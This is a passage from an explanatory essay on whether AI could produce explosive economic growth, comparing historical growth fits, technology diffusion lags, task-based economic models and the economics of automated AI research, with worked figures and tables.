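The early figures are partly guesses. World output in 10,000 BCE is an estimated 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, a conventional figure for bare subsistence. Roodman borrowed error ranges from a climate-modelling database: 5% either way for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. For most dates before 1500, he estimated income per person by assuming it rose and fell with population. As a result, average income in his series falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, although historians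 think the Black Death made surviving Europeans richer.

He checked how much this matters by shifting all the figures down or up, the oldest by the most, and the median date only moved to 2050 or 2043. That is reassuring about the general upward bend but less so about its shape, because shifting every figure in the same direction won't show whether growth rose gradually or in jumps.

A series of jumps in the growth rate also fits the historical data well. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits two million years of output with the sum of four exponential curves, each with a constant growth rate, and has an average error of 1.8%. The best single accelerating curve had an error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. The comparison somewhat favors the four exponentials, because they have eight adjustable numbers and the accelerating curve has three. Still, the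 industrial revolution looks more like one of Hanson's jumps than part of a smooth acceleration, and Roodman's own percentile test also supports this.

There is also some evidence for gradual acceleration. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been isolated from one another since the last ice age. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, as we would expect if more people produce more ideas. But five regions is a tiny sample, and Eurasia may have led because it had better plants and animals to domesticate. World growth seems to have risen throughout 1500–1900, which could be part of a long acceleration or one slow step. Ben Garfinkel, who wrote *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* after a long study of premodern growth, has proposed that it was one slow step.

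If growth rises in steps, the latest step could be the last, which seems to fit better with the view of economists who expect 2% growth. But in the version Hanson preferred, with three modes (hunting, farming and industry), the economy grew more than a hundred times faster in each new mode than in the one before. He concluded that if another mode arrived with a similar jump, the world economy would double about every two weeks.

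That figure deserves very little weight because it comes from only a handful of past jumps, one of them in the size of animal brains. Predictions of timing deserve equally little. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, its successor would have arrived in 1976 or 1996.

### Forty years from power station to productivity

Even a technology strong enough to start a new growth mode has to spread to workplaces. Roodman remarks in passing that real innovations take time to adopt, and economists consider this delay one of the main lessons of the last 150 years.

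The standard example comes from the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which compared electric motors with computers. Thomas Edison opened central power stations in New York and London in 1882. By 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Their share passed half in the early 1920s, and manufacturing productivity did not take off until then.

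Much of the delay came from how factories were built. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned long shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power to each machine. At first, owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The big gains came from giving every machine its own small motor. Factories could then be light, single-storey buildings with the machines in the order the work required, and workers could stop one machine without stopping the rest.

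All this required a new factory, and owners were slow to scrap old ones that still made money. Electricity also had to get cheaper, and engineers and architects had to learn how to design for it. TFP growth in American manufacturing was about five percentage points a year higher in 1919–29 than in the previous decade. David statistically attributed roughly half of that rise to the spread of these smaller motors.

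Computers followed a similar course. Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971. As late as 1987, the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American labour productivity grew about 1.5% a year in 1973–95 and nearly 3% a year in 1995–2004, then its growth slowed. Goldman Sachs's rule that booms start about twenty years after the breakthrough fits computers better than it fits electricity.

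The delays are longer across countries. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person. The average includes many poor countries, so the lag in the leading economies is shorter. But some forecasts of explosive growth are for world output, which also depends on poorer countries.

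If transformative AI followed lags of 20 to 45 years, most of its gains would come more than a decade after it arrives. But it isn't clear when to start counting, because businesses will probably have used weaker AI for years before then and may have already done some of the rebuilding.

Technologists also reply that AI differs from the electric motor because most office workers already have the computer and internet connection they need to use it. Much of the delay in electrification came from work that engineers, architects and managers had to do, such as redesigning factories, and sufficiently capable AI could do such work itself. Comin and Hobijn found that newer technologies have spread faster than older ones, which offers some support for this view. Davidson adds that the rewards for removing obstacles would be huge and that only one country would need to remove them. He notes that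 China grew by 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018 and that some businesses grow by 30%.

The reply is stronger for software than for anything physical. People can use a chatbot without new equipment, but an economy with a hundred million artificial workers needs chips and power stations to run them, and robots if the work is manual. China was copying technologies that already existed elsewhere. Hospitals would still need permission to change how they treat patients, and a company with a profitable old plant would have the same reason to keep it as a factory owner had in 1905. New companies built around AI could avoid some of this, but they would still have to take customers from the old ones.

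Davidson thinks there is a less than 50% chance that such obstacles would prevent 30% growth, but admits to having spent very little time on the question. We can't get a better estimate from the historical lags, because no earlier technology could help install itself.

### Which past is the right one?

Each forecast depends heavily on its comparison class, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar to AI.

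| Past cases used as a guide | What they suggest | What AI would have to be like |
|---|---|---|
| American income per person since 1870 | Growth of about 2% a year | Another tool that people use |
| World output since 10,000 BCE, as one curve | Growth above 30% by about 2043 | A replacement for workers that output can buy more of |
| World output as a series of modes | A sudden jump, at an unknown date | A change as deep as farming or industry |
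| Electric motors and computers | Gains that arrive decades late | Something companies must rebuild themselves around |

Smaller modeling choices also change the results. The curve that explodes in 2047 describes total output, which for most of history mainly reflected population size. When Roodman fitted the same equation to population alone, the median explosion date was 2175. When he fitted it to income per person, it failed badly, with the typical simulated world exploding before 6600 BCE. When he extended the output series back to a million years ago, the modeled chance that humanity would never take off was 98%.

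Sometimes a survey chooses the historical period for its respondents. One long-range survey that Davidson discusses showed economists growth rates for 1900–2000 but nothing earlier. On average, they forecast that world income per person would grow 2.1% a year to 2100, and all of them put a 90% chance on growth of less than 5%. They might have given the same forecasts after seeing earlier data, but the survey didn't test that.

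Fisher and Severini argue that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree more about history, including how far back to look, than about the technology. The table partly supports this, but its last column shows that the choice between rows also depends on what AI does. The American record is the better guide if AI helps people work, but the older record becomes relevant again if AI replaces them.

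More historical data of the same kind would therefore help less than one might hope. Perfect figures for output in every century since 10,000 BCE could show whether growth rose smoothly or in steps. *A note on historical economic growth* concludes that evidence of steps would somewhat weaken the case for explosive growth but not defeat it, since a world that has changed growth modes before might do so again. A sceptic could accept the same figures and argue that the last step has already happened.

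More years of 2% growth wouldn't settle the disagreement either. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, suggests that the last two centuries could be a "blip" in a longer acceleration, and accepts that steady growth is a reason to doubt transformative AI will arrive very soon. But Davidson's theory also predicts steady or slowing growth for as long as people do most of the work. Another decade of steady growth without AI that replaces workers would be about equally likely under both views of what happens after such AI arrives, so it should barely change the odds between those views.

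## Why do economic models give such different answers?

Past growth rates are a poor guide if AI replaces workers, so economists build models. They make assumptions about how much work AI will do and at what cost, then calculate the effect on output. The results range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to incomes that become infinite before 2060. The models are more similar than their results, which differ mostly because of a few inputs.

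### Four numbers multiplied together

The simplest calculation is

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving.

If AI affects a tenth of the economy's work, measured by cost, and makes it 30% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with about 3% fewer resources. Korinek and colleagues trace this method to a theorem by the economist Charles Hulten. The theorem holds for small savings in an efficient economy, no matter how easily one task can substitute for another, so bottlenecks don't matter yet.

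Acemoglu splits the share of tasks into two inputs: the share of the economy AI could affect, and the fraction of that share firms would find profitable to automate. He also multiplies by labour's share of value added, because the savings are on labour. The MIT Stone Center lists his four inputs alongside Aghion and Bunel's.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
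| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of value added | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

(Cunningham's list has a slightly higher ceiling for Acemoglu, 0.71%.)

The share of exposed tasks has the largest effect. Changing only that input from 20% to 60% raises Acemoglu's result from 0.66% to 2%. Also using Aghion and Bunel's share of tasks worth automating raises it to 4.3%. The other two inputs account for the rest. So the tenfold gap comes mostly from different estimates of how much work AI will reach within ten years (4.6% or 30% of tasks), and only slightly from how much it helps with those tasks.

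### When a task costs almost nothing

The formula stops working when savings are large. If AI did half of all work for free, the formula would give a gain of 50%, but the true gain could be much bigger because the people who used to do that work could do something else.

How much output grows depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can stand in for another. In a task model, output is a kind of average of how much of each task gets done, and the lower the elasticity, the more the scarcest tasks pull that average down. For example, a restaurant with free dishwashing can still serve only as many meals as its cooks can make.

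An elasticity of 0.5 makes the arithmetic easy, because output then behaves like the average speed of a journey. If a train covers half the route instantly, the journey takes half as long and the average speed doubles, but no train can make it more than double. Let *a* be the share of today's work that AI takes over, measured by cost, and suppose that people did all of it before. Then

1 / output = *a* / (amount done of each automated task) + (1 − *a*) / (amount done of each human task),

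with every amount starting at 1. When the automated tasks become free, their amount grows without limit and the term with *a* disappears. If the remaining workers carry on as before and nobody joins them, output can't exceed 1/(1 − *a*). If the displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − *a*) times as much labour, and the cap rises to 1/(1 − *a*)².

| Share of work automated | Cap if workers stay in their tasks | Yearly growth over a decade | Cap if workers move | Yearly growth over a decade |
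|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2.3% | 1.56 times | 4.6% |
| 50% | 2 times | 7.2% | 4 times | 14.9% |
| 90% | 10 times | 25.9% | 100 times | 58.5% |

This growth would be on top of any growth that would have happened without AI. Bottlenecks of this strength don't rule out fast growth. Automating half of all work in a decade could add nearly 15% a year, as much as Amodei's upper figure, if the automated work costs almost nothing and people find new jobs quickly.

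But a cap limits the level of output, so growth stops when the economy reaches the cap, unless AI takes over more tasks. In the GATE model from Epoch AI, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, while growth above 30% requires automating 50 to 70% of tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 30% of tasks can at most double output, which allows about four years of growth at 20%.

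At an elasticity of 1, output has no cap. If AI makes half of all tasks *x* times as productive, output is multiplied by the square root of *x*. A ten-thousandfold improvement therefore raises output 100-fold, and a millionfold improvement raises it 1,000-fold. People keep spending the same share of their income on the automated tasks, however cheap they become. Below 1, that share shrinks towards zero as the tasks get cheaper, and so does the benefit of further improvement.

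### Seventy years of automation, extended forward

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates how automation has worked since 1950 and uses the results to simulate the future. Jones and Tonetti chose an elasticity of 0.3, which makes bottlenecks tighter. The two caps then become 1/(1 − *a*) raised to the power 0.43 if workers stay in their tasks, and to the power 1.43 if they move. Automating half of all work therefore multiplies output by at most 1.35 if workers stay, or 2.7 if they move.

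In their examples, software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by 2% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by about 1% at 0.3. Cognitive work earns about a third of GDP. If machines did all of it with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by only 19% at an elasticity of 0.3 (the draft gives 18%). This assumes that the displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining human work and were equally good at it, GDP would rise by about 48%, according to a rough calculation at the same elasticity.

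To apply the model to history, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each one was in each decade. By these estimates, the automated share of tasks in American private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. People did only 19% of the tasks by then but still earned 58% of the income, as we would expect if the remaining human tasks limit output.

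One estimate is that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity, because most of that growth came from giving work to machines that then kept improving.

For the future, the model adds a loop in which the economy spends part of its output on research, research improves the machines, and better machines take over more tasks in production and in research itself. In one scenario, machines keep improving at the historical pace of private business. In the other, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, where their lead over people grew by 9.5 points a year.

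At the historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant 2% growth. At the computer industry's pace, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Later growth depends on what happens to the last tasks done by humans.

| Last human tasks | Historical pace | Computer industry's pace |
|---|---|---|
| People always keep 3% of tasks | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year | Income stays finite |
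| The human share shrinks for ever but never reaches zero | Growth eventually settles near 19% a year | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| Machines take over every task | Growth explodes, but not for at least 75 years | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |

Whether the loop explodes in the middle row depends on its strength, which is roughly

(yearly improvement of workers + yearly automation rate ÷ (1 − elasticity)) ÷ initial growth.

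The automation rate is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. It helps determine the strength of the feedback loop between automation and growth. Growth settles down if that strength is below 1 and keeps accelerating if it is above 1. The historical pace of automation gives a strength of (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7) ÷ 3, or about 1 (0.95 in the full model), and the computer industry's pace gives about 2. Changing only the elasticity, to 0.5, raises the historical figure to 1.3. A proper recalibration might give a different number, but the historical figure seems so close to 1 that a modest change in one uncertain input determines whether growth ever explodes.

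ChatGPT's estimates matter just as much. If the true automation rate is half the estimate, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The true lead could still be large, but the data would no longer show it.

Jones and Tonetti's numbers differ between drafts, and their March draft warns on its first page that they may change. The minimum lead across industries was 5 points in a February abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), but it is 3 points in the March draft. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites a version in which the fastest case reaches 13% by 2040. The blogger expects automation to come earlier and thinks that figure is far too low.

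### What the model holds fixed

In *AI and Our Economic Future*, an essay in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones (2026) expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era and finds it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth. But he also expects the large gains to be delayed. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as the computers people had in the 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate. Jones argues that growth will accelerate only once machines take over the vast majority of these "weak links", the tasks that hold back output. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post about the essay, takes it as a strong reason to expect modest effects until the 2030s or 2040s.

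Jones also has a connection to the AI industry, as one of the authors of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for the Anthropic Institute.

Coey objects that Jones and Tonetti's model contains nothing specific to AI, and that an economist could have built it ten years ago. In the model, research adds to a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task. In practice, a task that holds back the whole economy would be very valuable to whoever automates it, so companies would aim their research there. This seems to be Coey's strongest objection. Its force depends on whether the remaining tasks are bottlenecks because nobody has tried hard enough to automate them or because they are very difficult to automate. Jones and Tonetti point out that human walking, vision and dexterity evolved over millions of years, which suggests that some of the remaining tasks are very difficult.

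Coey also suggests adding a stock of digital workers that companies can expand by investing, since the slow growth of human labour is what most limits growth in the model. Machines in the model can already replace people one task at a time, so this change would matter mostly if firms could add digital workers much faster than other equipment. Another suggestion is to account for work that people and AI do together. In the model, better machines never make people better at the tasks they still do. But if teaching is the weakest link, for example, AI that helps teachers teach would strengthen it without replacing them.

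Finally, Coey doubts that research will keep working as it has for the past forty years. AI may help scientists combine earlier findings and choose better hypotheses, and the model doesn't separately include AI that improves AI. Each of these changes would probably raise growth, but the size of the effect is unknown because Coey hasn't built a model that includes them. Coey admits that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them.

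### If machines could do everything

Nobody in this debate claims that explosive growth is theoretically impossible. Moll and Imas write that "absolutely nothing" in standard growth theory keeps growth in single digits, and that a slightly modified undergraduate model can produce an explosion. Normally, each extra machine adds less output than the one before, because the number of people to work with the machines is limited. If machines can also do people's jobs, each extra machine adds as much as the one before.

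Even then, growth needn't be explosive straight away. If machines do everything, output grows at roughly

(share of output invested ÷ capital needed per unit of yearly output) − depreciation + yearly improvement in machines.

Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20% of its output, has capital worth 2.5 years of output and loses 5% of that capital a year to wear. Investment therefore adds 8% to capital each year and wear removes 5%, which leaves growth of 3%, plus about 4% if machines keep improving at the historical pace. But improvement also reduces the capital needed. If half a year's output in machines could produce what 2.5 years' worth does now, investment would add 40% a year instead of 8%. The speed of a growth explosion therefore depends heavily on how cheap the machines that replace people become.

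Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) expect AI workers to become cheap and numerous, and give three reasons why AI could speed up growth about tenfold. First, an economy that can buy more workers with its output regains the feedback loop that Davidson thinks broke around 1880. Second, the AI workforce could grow very quickly, because raising a human worker takes about twenty years and building a computer takes far less. Third, automating a large share of work within a few years would produce a one-off jump in output, like those in the table of caps. They also consider nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people intend, and conclude that none decisively rules out explosive growth.

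Moll and Imas accept the theory but doubt that its conditions will hold within 10 to 15 years. They list five:

- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI produces, rather than on messy jobs, human company or scarce land and materials.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber attacks don't destroy a large part of the gains.
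- Automated research makes technology itself improve explosively.

Some evidence counts against the condition about spending. According to Jones and Tonetti, computers' share of income in American private business rose to about 4.3% in the dot-com years and has since fallen to 3%, although computers are now everywhere. They became cheap faster than people found uses for them. AI's share of income could fall for the same reason.

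The claim that all five conditions are necessary has less support. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario reaches double-digit growth with almost no contribution from faster research, so a few years of such growth don't require explosive technological progress, though fifteen years might. Multiplying the probabilities of the five conditions together would also be a mistake, because cheap and capable AI would make several of them more likely at once.

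The task model shows roughly what Moll and Imas's figures imply. With an elasticity of 0.5, workers who move freely and ordinary growth of 2% a year, AI has to do at least 17% of today's work for growth to average 4.5% over 15 years, and at least 43% for it to average 10%. These are minimums because they assume the automated work is free.

Moll and Imas describe their 4 to 5% figure as a baseline, not a forecast. Erdil and Besiroglu set no date for AI that can replace human labour. Both pairs could be right if such AI arrives in 2040, or if it arrives in 2030 and companies take fifteen years to reorganise around it.

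### What Anthropic's extreme scenario assumes

Korinek and colleagues use the same multiplication as Acemoglu, but their model adds parts for investment and unemployment. They set the elasticity at 0.5. Their three scenarios differ mainly in the following inputs for 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people or firms use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
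| Resulting share of all work that involves AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Part of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every automated one | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| TFP gain by 2030 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP growth in 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

They estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected about 14% of tasks and people used it on those tasks about a tenth of the time, so it was involved in roughly 1.4% of all work. The extreme scenario requires that share to rise more than twentyfold in three and a half years, doubling about every nine or ten months. It also requires AI to create no new work for people. The model assumes AI does no physical work, so the scenario doesn't require robots.

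The 30% in the extreme column is the same share of tasks as in Aghion and Bunel's calculation, which gave a gain of only 0.68 points a year. The definitions aren't identical, but the extra growth comes from other differences. In the extreme scenario, AI makes each task 55% cheaper instead of 40%, and the change takes less than four years instead of ten. Firms also respond by investing, so the capital stock in 2030 is 56% larger than it would be without AI. GDP is 32% higher by 2030, but it would be 21% higher if savers and lenders supplied capital less readily, and 43% higher if they supplied any amount at today's return.

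Unlike the simple caps, the model lets only some workers move. Many of those whose jobs disappear are still looking for work in 2030, and unemployment among cognitive workers reaches 17.9%. Total labour income is about what it would have been without AI, so the owners of capital receive the whole gain. That makes Moll and Imas's question about who will buy the output more pressing, but Korinek and colleagues don't address it because their model assumes that everything the economy can produce is sold.

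Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says AI systems that improve themselves would probably drive the extreme scenario, but the model doesn't include that process. Instead, Korinek and colleagues choose how good AI will be in 2030 and calculate the consequences. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults and ran each complete set of answers through the model. The median result was GDP 8.6% higher by 2030, close to the substantial scenario, but the middle half of results ranged from 3% to 19%. Korinek and colleagues say today's data can't rule out any of their three scenarios.

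### Numbers that today's data can't supply

More data on AI use will soon improve some of these inputs, such as how often people use AI and how much time it saves them. The elasticity is harder to measure. Most of the evidence that Jones and Tonetti cite concerns substitution between capital and labour. One review of many studies found an average elasticity of 0.3, and newer papers estimate 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such figures as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also respond to prices by automating more. Korinek and colleagues' figure of 0.5 is based on an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and they note that other estimates are above 1, where the caps disappear.

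None of these studies covered an economy in which AI did a third of the work. At today's level of use, the elasticity hardly affects output, so it is hard to estimate from output data. The table shows this small effect for an economy where workers move freely.

| Elasticity | AI doubles productivity on 1.4% of work | AI makes half of all work a hundred times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Output rises 0.8% | Output rises 2.5-fold |
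| 0.5 | Output rises 0.8% | Output rises 3.3-fold |
| 1 | Output rises 1.0% | Output rises 10-fold |

An economist would have to detect a 0.2% difference in the level of output and be sure that AI had caused it. Studies of particular industries could provide better evidence, since AI already does a larger share of the work in some of them. But substitution within software may be a poor guide to substitution between software and nursing.

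The elasticity may also change as automation spreads, though economists usually assume a fixed value to keep the mathematics manageable. Firms might find ways to do without a scarce human task, which would raise the elasticity, or the last tasks might be the ones that nothing can replace. In the debate between Clancy and Besiroglu, the sceptical side warned that the further economists take a model from the setting it was built for, the more likely it is that a previously harmless simplification will distort the results.

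The last tasks to be automated raise the limit on output the most. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and workers can move to the tasks that remain, output is capped at 100 times today's level when AI has automated 90% of work, 400 times at 95% and 10,000 times at 99%. Jones and Tonetti suggest that the work left to humans might include calming a confused patient with dementia at night, running a kindergarten class and rewiring a renovated building. AI's record on programming and mathematics is very little evidence of whether such jobs make up 10% of the economy or 1%, or whether people would accept a machine doing them.

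Waiting for growth data may not help either, because Jones and Tonetti's three scenarios follow the same path for the next 75 years if automation continues at its historical pace.

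## Would automated AI research keep speeding itself up?

In Jones and Tonetti's scenarios, machines improve either at their historical pace or at the computer industry's. Both could be far too slow if AI takes over the work of improving AI, because better AI would do more research and produce still better AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that it might not, because each discovery uses up some of the easier ideas. AI could do all the research and still make slower and slower progress.

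### Two exponents

A standard equation for research, adapted from the economics of growth, is

*g* = *θ* · *R*^*λ* · *A*^(−*β*).

Here *A* is software efficiency, meaning how much AI developers get out of a given amount of computing power, and *g* is its growth rate. *R* is research effort and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra research effort speeds up software progress. It is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

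While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies hire. If AI does all of it, a doubling of *A* lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* grows in step with *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*), and it rises over time only if *λ* is larger than *β*, or equivalently if *λ*/*β* exceeds 1. This ratio, called the returns to research, is the number of doublings of efficiency that follow from one doubling of cumulative research effort.

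Suppose *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.5. Ten doublings multiply *A* by 1,024 and the growth rate by 1,024^0.1, which is 2. If *β* is 0.75 instead, the same ten doublings multiply the growth rate by 1,024^(−0.15), or about a third. The table assumes that software efficiency is tripling every year when AI takes over the research.

| | *λ* = 0.6, *β* = 0.5 | *λ* = 0.6, *β* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research | 1.2 | 0.8 |
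| Time for the first doubling | 7.3 months | 8 months |
| Time for the tenth doubling | 3.9 months | 20 months |
| Time for all ten | 4.6 years | 11 years |
| Growth in efficiency after that | Ninefold a year | 47% a year |

In the left-hand column, efficiency becomes infinite after about nine years, so the equation must stop applying before then, as with Roodman's curve. But the two columns start out nearly the same. After one year, efficiency would be 3.2 times its starting level with returns of 1.2 and 2.8 times with returns of 0.8.

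### Slowing down from a higher speed

Even with returns of 0.8, automation could speed up progress for several years, because AI researchers could greatly outnumber the people they replace. If automation raised research effort tenfold overnight, the growth rate would jump by a factor of 10^0.6, or about 4, and efficiency would grow about 80-fold a year instead of threefold. Growth would then slow because returns are below 1, but it would return to its old rate only after efficiency had risen 10,000-fold. That rise would take about four and a half years, compared with more than eight at the old rate.

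The threshold of 1 is also based on a fixed stock of chips. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. If the computing power used to run AI researchers grew at the same rate, returns of 0.8 would eventually give four doublings of software efficiency for every doubling of computing power, or one in less than two months. With returns below 1, then, software can't keep accelerating by itself, but AI progress could still be fast while computing power grows. That growth may not continue at this rate. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

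### What the returns have been so far

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers measure how much stronger each update makes it. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converts those gains into the extra computing time that would have strengthened the engine as much, and measures effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes. It estimates returns of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 and a 95% interval of about 0.54 to 1.12.

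Epoch AI also estimated returns in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), linear programming and programs that solve logic puzzles. The median estimate was above 1 in all four fields, but not by a statistically significant margin. Each estimate compares a single average rate of progress with a count of authors publishing on the subject. The computer vision figure measures how much computing power it takes to train a system, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much experience a system needs. Neither measures how many AI researchers a chip can run. A summary posted under Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) mentions a substantial chance of returns above 1 for language models too, but calls the data weak and the statistical models misspecified.

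For the American economy as a whole, published estimates are about 0.25 and 0.32. Probably the most useful finding here is that software seems to be much closer to the threshold than the rest of the economy, though nobody can say which side it is on. A chess engine is a single program with one goal and an agreed test of success, and much of AI research has none of these.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the returns to AI research more directly. If efficiency and effort both grow steadily, the returns equal the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. They take both to be tripling every year, which gives returns of 1.

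That is less informative than it looks, because estimates of algorithmic progress (the yearly gain in efficiency from better methods) vary widely. The last column of this table is still based on the assumption that effort triples.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied returns to research |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (the first and longest stage of training), small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
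| Pretraining, models at the frontier | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Reaching the level of GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 2.6 times | 0.9 |
| Pretraining, an estimate from 2024 | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages, an estimate from 2025 | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages, an estimate from 2026 | 10 times | 2.1 |

The estimates differ partly because the higher ones include improvements made after pretraining. But researchers also can't observe algorithmic progress directly. They usually calculate it the way economists calculate TFP, as the improvement left over after accounting for extra computing power, and information about the computing power used for models released since 2024 is scarce. The figure for effort is uncertain too. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year, and if total effort has only doubled each year, the 2024 estimate implies returns of 1.6 instead of 1.

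### Software copies itself, chips don't

AI research needs a lot of computing power as well as researchers, because researchers have to test their ideas, mostly by training models. By one estimate, only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, while the rest went into experiments and other training that didn't directly feed into a public product. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, but they would all have to share the computing power available for experiments.

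How much this matters again depends on the elasticity of substitution, this time between researchers and computing power. Researchers can sometimes replace experiments with more thinking, for example by picking out the few worth running or designing smaller ones that answer the same question. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out when software progress would explode on a fixed stock of chips. In the notation used here, their conditions are as follows.

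| Elasticity between researchers and computing power | Progress explodes if |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | *λ* is larger than *β* |
| Exactly 1 | *λ* × researchers' share of research effort is larger than *β* |
| Below 1 | *β* is negative, so ideas get easier to find |

With *λ* at 0.6, *β* at 0.5 and an elasticity of 1, progress keeps speeding up only if researchers account for more than five-sixths of research effort. If experiments account for half, ten doublings of efficiency cut the growth rate to a quarter, whereas they would double it if researchers accounted for all the effort. If the elasticity is below 1, chips cap total research effort however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then explode only if each idea made the next one easier to find, and in that case human researchers could set off the explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

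One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers, using 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. This suggests that the two are good substitutes, with an estimated elasticity of 2.6.

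Whitfill and Wu then fitted the same data with a different measure of computing power. Realistic experiments get bigger as models do, so this measure counts how many experiments near the size of a frontier model each company could afford. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. With this measure, the estimated elasticity is −0.1, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero means that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

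The data are too poor to show which of the two answers is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed that it was a third of training computing power at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI. The later estimate for OpenAI would put research computing power at nine times that of the final training runs. An error in the ratio doesn't matter if it is the same factor throughout, but if the true ratio changed over time, both elasticities could be wrong. The assumption also keeps each company's number of near-frontier experiments constant over time, although that number is one of the two inputs in the second version.

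The higher estimate is fragile as well. It falls to 1.5 when the sample starts in 2020, and below 1, to 0.89, when computing prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu nevertheless describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar.

Much may depend on how well small experiments predict full-scale results. If a test on a thousandth of the chips gives the right answer, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. That one-off gain wouldn't by itself change the long-run condition, but AI that kept getting better at learning from small tests would keep loosening the limit that chips put on experiments.

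People can also be a bottleneck, as long as AI can't do some research tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) distinguishes software progress that gets more AI research out of each chip from progress that reduces the share of tasks only humans can do. Its model treats tasks as complements, so running more copies of an AI does little to make up for the tasks it can't do. A rough calculation assumes an elasticity of 0.5 between research tasks, practically free AI labour, and the same exponents of 0.6 and 0.5. Under those assumptions, growth would speed up only if each doubling of software efficiency let AI take over at least a quarter of the tasks that still needed people. The paper's model leaves out limits on computing power, which would be an additional constraint.

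### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know the exact form of these bottlenecks. They ask how much one step around the loop strengthens the next, and multiply three numbers:

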